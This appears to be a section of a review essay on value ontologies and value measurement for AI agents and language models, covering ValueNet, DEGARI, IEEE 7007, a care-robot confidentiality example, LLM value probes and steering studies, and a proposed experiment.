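An ontology for agents has to connect values with the agents who hold them, the norms that serve them and the contexts where those norms apply. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published the Value Awareness Engineering ontology in 2024 for this purpose. Its references include ValueNet, the foundational ontology DOLCE, and ODRL, a web standard for stating permissions, prohibitions and duties. They also include research on selecting norms for a group of agents by how well the norms promote certain values. To compare norms that way, a program needs a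 number for how well each outcome serves a value, which an OWL class does not supply.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also cite Pellet, an OWL reasoner, and OOPS!, an online scanner for common modelling mistakes. Neither tool tests whether an agent makes better choices with the ontology, and it is unconfirmed whether any agent has used it.

The two designs could work together. When a patient says "please don't tell my daughter", a robot could use a graph that starts from language to detect that the request involves a value, then use an ontology that starts from decisions to find which of its possible actions would go against that value. Any mistake in the first step would carry over into the second.

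### Recommending museum objects

The SPICE museum project, for which De Giorgis and colleagues did their work on ValueNet, also produced DEGARI 2.0, a program that uses moral foundations to make recommendations. Kadastik, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Exploring Values in Museum Artifacts in the SPICE project*. The program labels museum objects with values and emotions so that a guide can suggest objects with a similar or opposite moral tone. The researchers hope this will bring visitors out of their echo chambers.

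DEGARI uses a logic of typical properties. An ordinary OWL axiom about a class holds for every member, whereas this logic can state that typical members of *C* are also *D*, with a probability *p* between 0.5 and 1:

*p* :: T(*C*) ⊑ *D*

In this logic, each such statement is independently true or false, and a scenario is one combination of true and false statements. If two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the scenario in which both are true has a probability of 0.72, and the one in which only the first is true has a probability of 0.18. DEGARI uses these scenarios to merge a value and an emotion into a hybrid concept, such as "degradation-disgust", with at most seven typical features. An object falls under the hybrid concept if its description contains all the fixed features and at least 30% of the typical ones.

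Kadastik and colleagues ran the program on 12 objects from the Hecht Museum in Haifa and used Wikipedia pages as the descriptions. They print three results:

| Object | Words that matched | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult | molestation, weapon | degradation, disgust |
| Roman war gear | brutality, violently | betrayal, aggressiveness |
| Bar Kochva rebellion | surprise, torture, kill | sanctity, awe |

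"Torture" is mislabeled as a sign of sanctity because of a table that the builders made by hand to match moral values with the emotions in Robert Plutchik's theory. The table matches sanctity with awe, which Plutchik treats as a mixture of fear and surprise. This is probably why "torture" and "kill" count as signs of awe. The awe that people feel in a cathedral is a different emotion with the same name. The table also matches awe with authority, so awe does not distinguish sanctity from authority.

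Sanctity and degradation are opposites, so a guide that followed these labels could offer visitors the catapult as a contrast to the rebellion, even though both got their labels largely from words about violence. The logic can't prevent this, because the last step only compares words, and two words were enough to label the catapult.

Kadastik and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They report no accuracy score, no test with visitors and no run without the ontology, so their results do not show that it improves the recommendations. They expect more classifications once the descriptions include comments from curators and visitors.

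SPICE did collect such material. *Citizen Experiences in Cultural Heritage Archives* (Daga, 2024) describes case studies at five museums. At the Hecht Museum, school students wrote short essays about a historical rebellion in Galilee, and at a gallery in Turin, visitors made stories that recorded their reactions to the art. But Daga's example of automated reasoning in these applications is the classification of emotions, not values.

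### Characters that rank their values

Rossana Damiano, one of ValueNet's designers, has also worked on characters for interactive stories. *A Character Model with Moral Emotions* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2014) gives each character a set of goals and a set of values, and each value has a numerical priority and a list of conditions that violate it. This is an agent model, not an OWL ontology, but it includes the priorities that ValueNet lacks.

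Before acting, the character predicts the emotions that each plan would cause it to feel:

reward = (joy + pride) − (shame + distress)

Joy comes from achieving a goal and distress from losing the chance to achieve one. Pride comes from restoring a value that was under threat, and shame from putting a value at stake. For a plan *π* that puts the values *v* at stake, the shame is:

shame(*π*) = *P*(*π*) × Σ (*r*(*v*) + *d*(*v*)) / *E*(*π*)

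Here *P* is the plan's chance of success, *E* is its cost, *r* is the priority of the value, and *d* is how widely society shares it.

In one story, Charlie wants a rose from his uncle's nursery for his girlfriend, and asks his cousin Wallace for the key. Their uncle doesn't want anyone to go in. Wallace gives honesty a priority of 7.0 and loyalty to Charlie 8.5. Each plan has a single step that cannot fail. Leaving *d* aside, Wallace's shame would be 7.0 if he handed over the key and 8.5 if he refused, so he hands it over.

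Battaglino and Damiano asked 42 people to read three stories, put themselves in the character's place, and choose between two actions. Overall, 81% chose the same action as the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, the website displayed the character's ranking of values, so participants could see which value was supposed to matter more. After each story, it also showed them the model's answer and scored them on how well they matched it. About two thirds agreed with the model on the first story, and almost everyone did on the third.

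Battaglino and Damiano acknowledge that participants may have adapted to the set-up and recommend presenting the stories in random order. The first story is therefore the fairest test, and the model did only moderately better than chance on it. More encouragingly, participants who ranked the values differently from the character chose the model's action nearly as often as those who agreed with the character. People can evidently reason from a ranking they do not share, and an agent that serves several people would have to do the same.

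The model also failed to predict that about a quarter of participants would choose pride in the first story. Some said they were proud of having stayed loyal or done the right thing. The model generates pride only when an action restores a value under threat, so a robot built on it would not express pride in keeping a patient's secrets year after year.

The formula has another problem, which did not show up in these stories because all their plans had one step. It divides both joy and shame by cost. This makes sense for joy, since a reward is worth less if it takes more effort, but not for shame. If each step has the same cost, a ten-step betrayal produces only a tenth of the shame of a one-step betrayal.

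The three stories do not show what values contribute, because every character in them had values. *Narrative Scenarios as a Testbed for Moral Agents* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2014) proposes using stories to evaluate the emotions of moral agents. In a related experiment, Battaglino and Damiano included a condition in which characters had goals but no values, and so felt only distress. Participants rated how believable and complete the characters' emotions were. This is the right comparison, but it is unconfirmed which version participants found more believable.

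A related project does use an ontology, called Drammar. *Coupling conceptual modeling and rules for the annotation of dramatic media* (Lombardo, Battaglino and colleagues, 2014) presents its classes for the agents, actions, plans, emotions and values in a play. *The ontology of drama* (Damiano, Lombardo and Pizzo, 2019) describes it as an OWL 2 model that researchers can apply to any medium. A person describes a scene with these classes, and if-then rules then infer which actions carry out which intentions and what each character feels.

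The main example is the scene in which Hamlet asks Ophelia where her father is. Hamlet guesses correctly that her father is hiding in the room, but Ophelia says he is at home. Hamlet feels distress because he had believed her to be honest, and anger because she lied. Lombardo and colleagues compared the inferred emotions of the main characters in four plays with those chosen by a human annotator. This comparison tests the classes, the rules and the description of the scene together, so it does not isolate what the values add.

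Drammar is used to explain what characters have done, and the character model is used to choose what they will do. *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo) suggests one way to get from describing actions to choosing them. When a situation puts one of the agent's values at stake, the agent adopts the goal of restoring that value. This goal competes with the agent's other goals, so the agent still needs priorities among them.

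### A standard vocabulary for robots

In November 2021, IEEE (2021), an engineering association that issues technical standards, published IEEE 7007-2021, an ontology for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems. The same working group is now developing an ontology of AI risks based on this one.

*Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard made up of five ontologies. Four cover norms and ethical principles, data protection, transparency, and ethical violations, and the fifth is a small general ontology that supports them. The standard's axioms are written in Common Logic, which can express more than OWL.

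In this scheme, a robot perceives a situation, selects a plan that suits it, and carries out the plan's actions. An ethical theory prescribes norms and can limit which plans are available. For example, a designer could restrict a care robot to plans that a theory of medical duty prescribes. Houghtaling and colleagues say that even an industrial robot that stops when it detects movement follows a kind of duty-based ethics, though this standard is broad enough to include a lift door with a sensor.

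The ethical vocabulary centres on norms and theories rather than values. A principle such as autonomy can appear as the reason for an action, as when a home care robot accepts an elderly person's refusal to take medicine on time. It is unconfirmed whether the full standard also defines a class for values.

The standard has a category for ethical dilemmas, which are cases where the norms for an action conflict or no option is clearly acceptable. A robot can use it to record that it faces a dilemma. Houghtaling and colleagues state that the ontology does not describe what counts as ethical behaviour in a given context, so whoever builds the robot has to decide how to resolve the dilemma.

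IEEE 7007 includes four example use cases drawn from the working group's analysis of the field. It is unclear whether anyone has compared a robot's behaviour with and without the standard's vocabulary.

In the data protection ontology, which is more specific, health data is a kind of personal data, and consent connects a person, a piece of data and the organisation that receives it. Houghtaling and colleagues caution that these terms may have different legal meanings in different places, so builders have to adapt them.

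### A care robot and a secret

Suppose that Mr Novak lives alone with a care robot. He faints in the kitchen, and asks the robot not to tell his daughter Eva. The robot is also under instructions to report anything that endangers his health. A builder could describe the case with these triples, in simplified notation:

- record-1 – *records* – faint-1
- faint-1 – *is a* – Danger
- refusal-1 – *is a* – Refusal
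- refusal-1 – *made by* – Novak
- refusal-1 – *covers* – record-1
- refusal-1 – *recipient* – Eva
- tell-Eva – *discloses* – record-1
- tell-Eva – *recipient* – Eva
- stay-silent – *withholds* – record-1
- confidentiality – *serves* – Privacy
- reporting – *serves* – Safety

The refusal is an entity, like a judgment in ValueNet's core module, because it involves a person, a record and a recipient. The builder has to enter it explicitly, because an OWL reasoner would not infer Mr Novak's refusal from a missing consent form.

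Two rules represent the norms:

1. Refusal(*x*) ∧ covers(*x*, *d*) ∧ recipient(*x*, *r*) ∧ discloses(*a*, *d*) ∧ recipient(*a*, *r*) → violates(*a*, confidentiality)
2. withholds(*a*, *d*) ∧ records(*d*, *e*) ∧ Danger(*e*) → violates(*a*, reporting)

Under the first rule, an action violates confidentiality if it discloses a record to someone a refusal excludes. Under the second, withholding the record of a danger violates the duty to report. An ordinary OWL class definition can't check that the refusal and the action involve the same record and the same recipient, so the builder needs if-then rules like those in Drammar.

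The reasoner derives that telling Eva violates confidentiality and that staying silent violates the duty to report. A query then finds what each violation costs:

```
SELECT ?action ?value
WHERE { ?action  violates  ?norm .
        ?norm    serves    ?value }
```

It returns Privacy for telling Eva and Safety for staying silent. These facts do not contradict each other, so the ontology remains consistent. The conflict is practical, because each of the robot's two options breaks a norm.

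The ontology can also help with finding a way out. This query asks for actions with no recorded violation:

```
SELECT ?action
WHERE { robot  canDo  ?action .
        FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?action  violates  ?norm } }
```

With only the two options, the query returns nothing. If the robot can also tell Mr Novak's doctor, the query returns that action, because the refusal excludes only Eva. The suggestion is useful, and a nurse could check the triples behind it. But Mr Novak may have meant that the robot should tell nobody, and mentioned his daughter because she was the person he had in mind.

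The query also treats the failure to find a violation as proof that there is none. If a builder adds an action that uploads the record to a website but forgets to enter what it discloses, the query will return that action too. A planner, or a language model acting as an agent, has to supply the list of possible actions, and somebody has to describe each one fully.

A programmer could handle this one case with a few lines of ordinary code, without an ontology. The ontology becomes worth the effort when there are many patients, norms and kinds of action, because one rule then covers them all. A fair test would give two robots the same planner and the same new situations, but give one the ontology and the other a plain list of forbidden actions. Nurses who had not seen either robot's output would mark the conflicts, and the testers would count how many of them each robot found.

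### Where the ontology stops

If the doctor is unavailable, the robot has only two options, and there is a norm against each. As with the two museum visitors, the reasoner can't determine which value should take precedence, so the designer has to add priorities, as Battaglino and Damiano do for their characters.

The result depends on whose priorities the designer adds. Suppose that Mr Novak gives privacy 8 and safety 6, while Eva gives privacy 5 and safety 9. As in Wallace's case, each option costs the priority of the value it damages:

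| Whose priorities | Cost of telling Eva | Cost of staying silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Novak's | 8 | 6 | stay silent |
| Eva's | 5 | 9 | tell Eva |

The ontology can record both rankings and who holds each, but it can't determine which should count. Many people would say that Mr Novak's should, because it is his health and his secret. Some would change their minds if the faint had left him confused. A person has to make that judgment and add it as a rule.

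The numbers also don't reflect how bad the damage would be or how likely it is. Staying silent reduces safety by the same amount whether Mr Novak is very unlikely to faint again or almost certain to. The conflict depends on the triple that marks the faint as a danger. Without that triple, the second rule does not apply, and staying silent appears to break no norm.

A builder could let a medical program decide this triple. Suppose that the program predicts a 12% chance of a serious fall within a month. OWL can define a danger by a threshold:

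```
Danger EquivalentTo:
    Event and (riskOfSeriousFall some xsd:decimal[>= 0.10])
```

The reasoner then classifies the faint as a danger. If the estimate were 8%, it would not, and the robot would find no objection to keeping the secret. The medical program supplies the 12% estimate, but somebody has to choose the 10% threshold, and whoever does so weighs Mr Novak's safety against his privacy.

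No threshold can determine whether certain outcomes are harmful. If Eva finds out, she may persuade her father to move into a care home, where he would be safer but would lose his house and his routine. He might see as harm what she sees as care. The ontology can record both judgments and who made them, but someone has to decide whether the move counts as harm before the robot can use "avoid harm" as a reason to speak or stay silent.

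## What can a language model gain from a value ontology?

Mr Novak's robot could use only the facts and rules that a builder had entered. A language model would start with far more, because its training text describes many people who keep secrets, worry about elderly parents and argue about which matters more. A sceptic would say that the model already connects words and situations to values, so a hand-built graph can only repeat some of those connections and add mistakes. The detection scores support this view, since language models probably find values in text more accurately than the ValueNet graph does.

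Researchers could use a value ontology as a shared vocabulary for measuring a model's values, or as a structure for steering the model towards chosen ones. The model could look up facts in the ontology while answering. The ontology could also serve as a record that people inspect and correct.

### What models represent without a graph

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for values inside six open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in a text. The researchers tested whether a value such as curiosity corresponds to a direction in these activations, and whether a direction learned from abstract statements about curiosity also appears in stories that never use the word.

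For each of ten values, including patriotism, equality, courage and rest, they took four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones. A model then expanded each sentence into an explanation of up to 80 words.
2. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value.
3. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these scores from the activations.
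4. They applied the probe to new explanations, to stories about concrete events, and to written reasoning about decisions.

If *x* is the list of activations for a word, the probe's score is:

score = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* is the learned direction and *b* is a learned constant. One example is a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probe for curiosity should score it highly even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probes scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about other values, for explanations, stories and decisions.

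This is good evidence for the sceptic's view. A trigger graph is meant to connect concrete events with abstract values, and these models learned such connections in training without anyone choosing frames for them.

The probes don't show that the models represent relations between values, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that really understands curiosity should place it nearer to openness than to conformity, but their main tests only compare matching texts with non-matching ones. Their ten values are also fairly easy to tell apart. Patriotism and rest, for example, are much less alike than Schwartz's caring and dependability.

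They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour, by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations. This made a model more likely to judge an event relevant to the value and to choose the action that fits it. It had no clear effect on judgments about the abstract explanations, and they suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract explanations, so a small change to the activations would hardly affect their answers. Judgments about events would be easier to change, because the researchers had removed the events about which the models were nearly certain.

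### Measuring a model's values

Schwartz's theory has already provided a useful vocabulary for comparing models with people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They mapped the models' answers, and about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, onto Schwartz's ten values. The models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

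This comparison needs ten names, their definitions and a way to convert answers into scores. It doesn't need OWL axioms, and an ontology's fixed identifiers would help only modestly.

Models can also measure values inconsistently even when they share a vocabulary. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts support or oppose Schwartz's values, and the ratings pointed in opposite directions for 48% of the texts. Having the models rank the texts instead reduced this to 29%.

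A more serious problem is that a model's description of its values may not match its choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts in which people ask for advice. For each situation, two language models wrote actions to express each of Schwartz's ten values. Each question offers four of these actions, each expressing a different value.

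Ten models answered the questions, and 47 Americans answered a sample of them. Both groups also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices expressed was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

Both figures are rough, because each compares average scores on only ten values. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.32 across ten points is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models hardly reduces this uncertainty, because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair.

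The quality of the advice may also affect which option is chosen. In one question, a parent is upset that her former partner plans to introduce their son to his new girlfriend without discussing it with her first. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about their earlier agreement, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or to remind the father of family traditions. Someone may choose the meeting because it is the most sensible suggestion, regardless of the value it was meant to express. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, as one would expect if the actions written for some values were usually better advice.

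In a second experiment, more relevant to value graphs, the researchers named a value and asked four models to pick the action that fits it. The models were right 88.7% of the time, close to the 91.3% that two experts achieved on a sample of 50 questions. A graph that links actions to values would therefore have added little to what these models could already infer.

The models did slightly worse when they had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, averaging 3.9% and reaching 6.6% for achievement. So a developer who labels a model "benevolent" in its instructions cannot assume that its choices will be benevolent and has to test them.

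The benchmark *Value Portrait* offers a better way to choose such labels. People rate how similar each answer is to their own thoughts, and the researchers correlate these ratings with their scores for each value. An answer can count as a sign of benevolence because people who score high on benevolence tend to identify with it. The builders of a trigger graph could check doubtful links in the same way.

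### Steering a model towards chosen values

Simple instructions already steer models quite well without a graph. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 dialogues, either with a neutral instruction or with one that named a Schwartz value. A classifier checked whether each value was present before and after the reply. The score is higher when the reply adds or keeps a value, and lower when it loses or fails to add one. On a scale from 0 to 1, naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83. The classifier makes many mistakes (its F1 was 0.66), but the gain is large.

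ValueFlow, the system that Kim and colleagues built, has much more structure. It combines Schwartz's values and the moral foundations with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and a classification of human rights by Karel Vasak. Except for the duties, which form a plain list, each theory becomes a hierarchy of two or three levels. The construction has three stages:

1. Seven language models vote on where each text belongs, starting with the broadest categories. A category wins with five votes or a lead of two, and people settle the cases that remain unresolved.
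2. A program groups texts from all four theories by meaning, and GPT-4.1 summarises each group in a sentence. After filtering, this gives 274 "anchors", such as "Take money from the rich and give it to the poor."
3. The researchers train an embedding model, which represents each text as a point in space, to put texts with similar labels close together. They then train it to put texts near their anchors.

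For a text *i* and another text *j* with the same labels down to some level, the training penalty in the third stage is:

−log( exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₐ exp(*s*ᵢₐ) )

Here *s* is the similarity between two points, and the sum covers every other text *a* in the batch. The penalty falls as *i* moves closer to *j* and away from the rest. Averaging the penalty over all levels puts texts that share a narrow value closer together than texts that share only a broad one.

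The anchors connect theories more loosely than subclass links do. An anchor can group texts about tradition with texts about authority because they describe similar situations, without implying that every case of one is a case of the other. But a reasoner can't derive anything from an anchor.

To measure how strongly an answer expresses a value, Kim and colleagues first had models compare pairs of texts, using about 10,000 texts for each of 32 values. They assumed that a text with strength *θ*ᵢ beats one with strength *θ*ⱼ with probability:

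Pr(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*θ*ᵢ) / (exp(*θ*ᵢ) + exp(*θ*ⱼ))

They found the strengths that best explained the results and scaled them from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it three times among five of these texts. People who compared pairs of texts agreed with the system's order 85.3% of the time.

The steering used ordinary prompts, which typically told the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and then gave a definition. Across 500 questions, Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed their answers most. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Conformity was among the hardest values to steer, and it had also improved least in Abbo and Belpaeme's test.

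None of this shows that the hierarchy helps, because the prompts did not include it. The ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a system) vary the number of reference texts, the number of rankings and the judge, but none repeats the steering without the hierarchy.

The nearest thing to such a test replaces a value with two related ones. For example, instead of telling a model to reject conformity, the prompt tells it to reject conformity to rules and interpersonal conformity. These are the average scores:

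| Target value | Values named instead | Reject: direct | Reject: replaced | Support: direct | Support: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| benevolence | caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| conformity | conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| face | power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| humility | conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

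Models told directly to reject conformity still gave answers that supported it, and naming its two parts in the prompt reversed this. But humility moved the other way, and there are only four examples. The longer prompts may also have worked better because they were more specific. A prompt with two rewordings of the definition of conformity would test this explanation.

In another experiment, the researchers fed value embeddings directly into a model through a small trained network, but this had a weak effect on the model's answers.

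They also built value profiles of 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions. They put each profile in a prompt and had models predict the group's most common answers. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. That comparison is unfair because the profiles contained information from the group's answers. Giving the model the same 5% of answers as plain text would show whether converting them into values helped.

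When a prompt asked for two similar values, their effects roughly added up, but when it asked for two opposed values, one tended to outweigh the other. The models therefore reproduced some of the pattern in Schwartz's circle without being given it, which also supports the sceptic's view.

### Graphs built from conversations and votes

Other researchers have collected values from people or models instead of starting with a psychological theory. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They extracted the values that the models' answers stated or demonstrated, without using a fixed list, and arranged 3,307 of them in a taxonomy. The summary *Discovering Values in Real-World Language Model Interactions* reports over 300,000 conversations and five top-level domains in the taxonomy.

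Everyday requests can involve values without mentioning any. Anthropic's *Values in the wild* gives the example of a parent who asks how to look after a new baby. The answer may emphasise safety or convenience, and the paper's taxonomy of values lets researchers count such choices.

A value's place in this taxonomy means that Claude expressed it and that it resembles the values grouped with it, not that it is desirable or that people hold it. The taxonomy also has nothing like ValueNet's axioms for opposition.

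The list has been useful for building tests, with mixed results. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* uses 43,960 questions, each of which lets a model express either of two values. The questions draw on 3,302 values based on the Claude study, such as "dramatic craft" and "copyright respect". The rankings sometimes predicted a model's behavior on other questions, but not consistently. Because this is a test of the rankings, it doesn't show whether the taxonomy groups the values well.

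In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose the moral graph, which comes from people's judgments about what is wise, as a target for training models. In a 2024 talk of the same title about the work, Klingefjord objects that people can't tell from a word like "freedom" how or when it applies. The moral graph therefore uses "values cards". Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes a card as a readable account of how a value guides a person's attention and balances concerns when they make a choice.

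A language model interviews participants to help them write their cards. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context, and the graph stores each result as a context and two cards. For example, the context might be a user asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. One card might be about giving complete information, and another about helping the user work out what matters to her. A link from the first card to the second would mean that participants judged the second wiser for this kind of request.

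The three resources make quite different claims:

| Resource | Source | Size | What a typical link means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet ontology | psychological theories, word lists and lexical databases | thousands of triggers | a word is a sign of a value, or one value is opposed to another |
| Claude taxonomy | Claude's answers to users | 3,307 values | a narrower value belongs to a broader group |
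| Moral graph | interviews and votes | 500 participants in the first trial | people judged one value wiser than another in a context |

Mr Novak's robot lacked a way to choose between conflicting values, and the links in the moral graph come closest to providing one. A moral graph could record which consideration people think is wiser when a patient asks for secrecy. But a link about abortion advice would not settle Mr Novak's case, and other people's votes about secrecy might not reflect what he wants.

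*OpenAI x DFT* reports on the first trial, which OpenAI funded and which covered divisive topics with 500 participants sampled to represent the US population. According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post by the same researchers, 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if their own value had not won. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert.

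These results are encouraging for a way of settling disagreements, but they don't show that a model trained on the graph gives better advice. The interviews could also have affected the votes, because a card may seem wiser if the language model helped to phrase it well.

### Facts to look up while answering

A program can also retrieve facts from a graph when a user asks a question. It identifies the people, records and actions in the request, queries the graph for facts about them, and adds the results to the model's prompt. Whether this helps depends on which facts the model lacks:

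| Fact | Would a model have it from training? |
|---|---|
| Keeping a secret can protect someone's privacy. | almost certainly |
| Self-direction tends to conflict with conformity. | probably |
| Mr Novak asked the robot not to tell Eva that he fainted. | no |
| His care service requires a report after every faint. | no, if the rule is internal |
| He ranks privacy above safety. | no, unless he has said so in the conversation |

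The sceptic's argument applies only to the first two facts. A larger model would also lack the other three, so the case for retrieval is strongest for information about particular people, current rules and recorded decisions.

These facts don't require a theory of values, however, and for one patient a note saying "Don't tell Eva" would be enough. With thousands of patients, a query can find every refusal that covers a given record and recipient, while a search through notes might miss one worded differently.

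Retrieving general value labels is riskier, because most moral labels that the ValueNet detector gave to tweets did not match the annotators'. A language model might ignore the wrong labels or rely on them.

Looking facts up repeatedly could help a model in long conversations. Kim and colleagues told two models to support or reject benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation, and the effect of either instruction gradually faded. A program could counteract this by retrieving the user's priorities at each turn, although repeating the original instruction might work just as well.

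### A record that people can correct

Retrieved facts are much easier to change than what a model learned in training. A developer can list the facts a program retrieved for an answer, and a user can dispute them. If Mr Novak changes his mind about Eva, somebody can delete the record of his refusal, and later prompts will no longer contain it.

But the list shows only what the model received. The model may have ignored a fact, misread it or relied on something from its training. Deleting a faulty link from the graph would stop the program from retrieving it, but would not remove any similar association inside the model. The trace of a graph-based detector is more informative because the detector gets its labels only from the graph.

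A builder could get some of that reliability back by checking the model's proposed action outside the model. Suppose the model proposes to tell Eva. A program translates the proposal into triples, and a check against the rule about refusals finds a violation before the robot acts. A correction to the rule or the record of refusals then takes effect even if it doesn't change what the model proposes. The check can still fail if the program mistranslates the proposal, for instance by leaving out that a message to the whole family will reach Eva.

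### The missing experiment

It is unclear whether anyone has compared a language model's answers with and without a value graph. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* makes a similar comparison using retrieved moral knowledge, but it tests how well models detect values in text, not how they give advice or choose actions.

A suitable test could use 600 situations like Mr Novak's. Half would require only general knowledge about values, and half would depend on local facts such as a patient's refusal. The same model would respond to each situation with five different prompts:

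| Prompt | Added information |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | local facts and value links from the graph |
| C | the same local facts in plain sentences, without value links |
| D | the same as B, but with the names of the values shuffled |
| E | the same as C, plus definitions of the values |

The comparison of B with C matters most. Prompt A is bound to do badly on the local situations because it lacks the facts, so beating it there would not be evidence for a value ontology. If B beat C but not E, the definitions would be enough and the links would be unnecessary. If D did as well as B, the links would not need to be correct.

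Raters who did not know which prompt had produced an answer would check whether the answer identified the values at stake, respected any recorded refusal and avoided inventing a conflict. With 300 situations of each kind, the test would usually detect an improvement from 70% to 80%. Each prompt should run several times, because models can answer subjective questions inconsistently. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, two models chose emojis for tweets, and more than half of the queries produced different answers over five runs.

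The test should include a small model as well as a leading one. A small model that runs on the robot is probably worse at connecting situations to values, so the graph would help it more.
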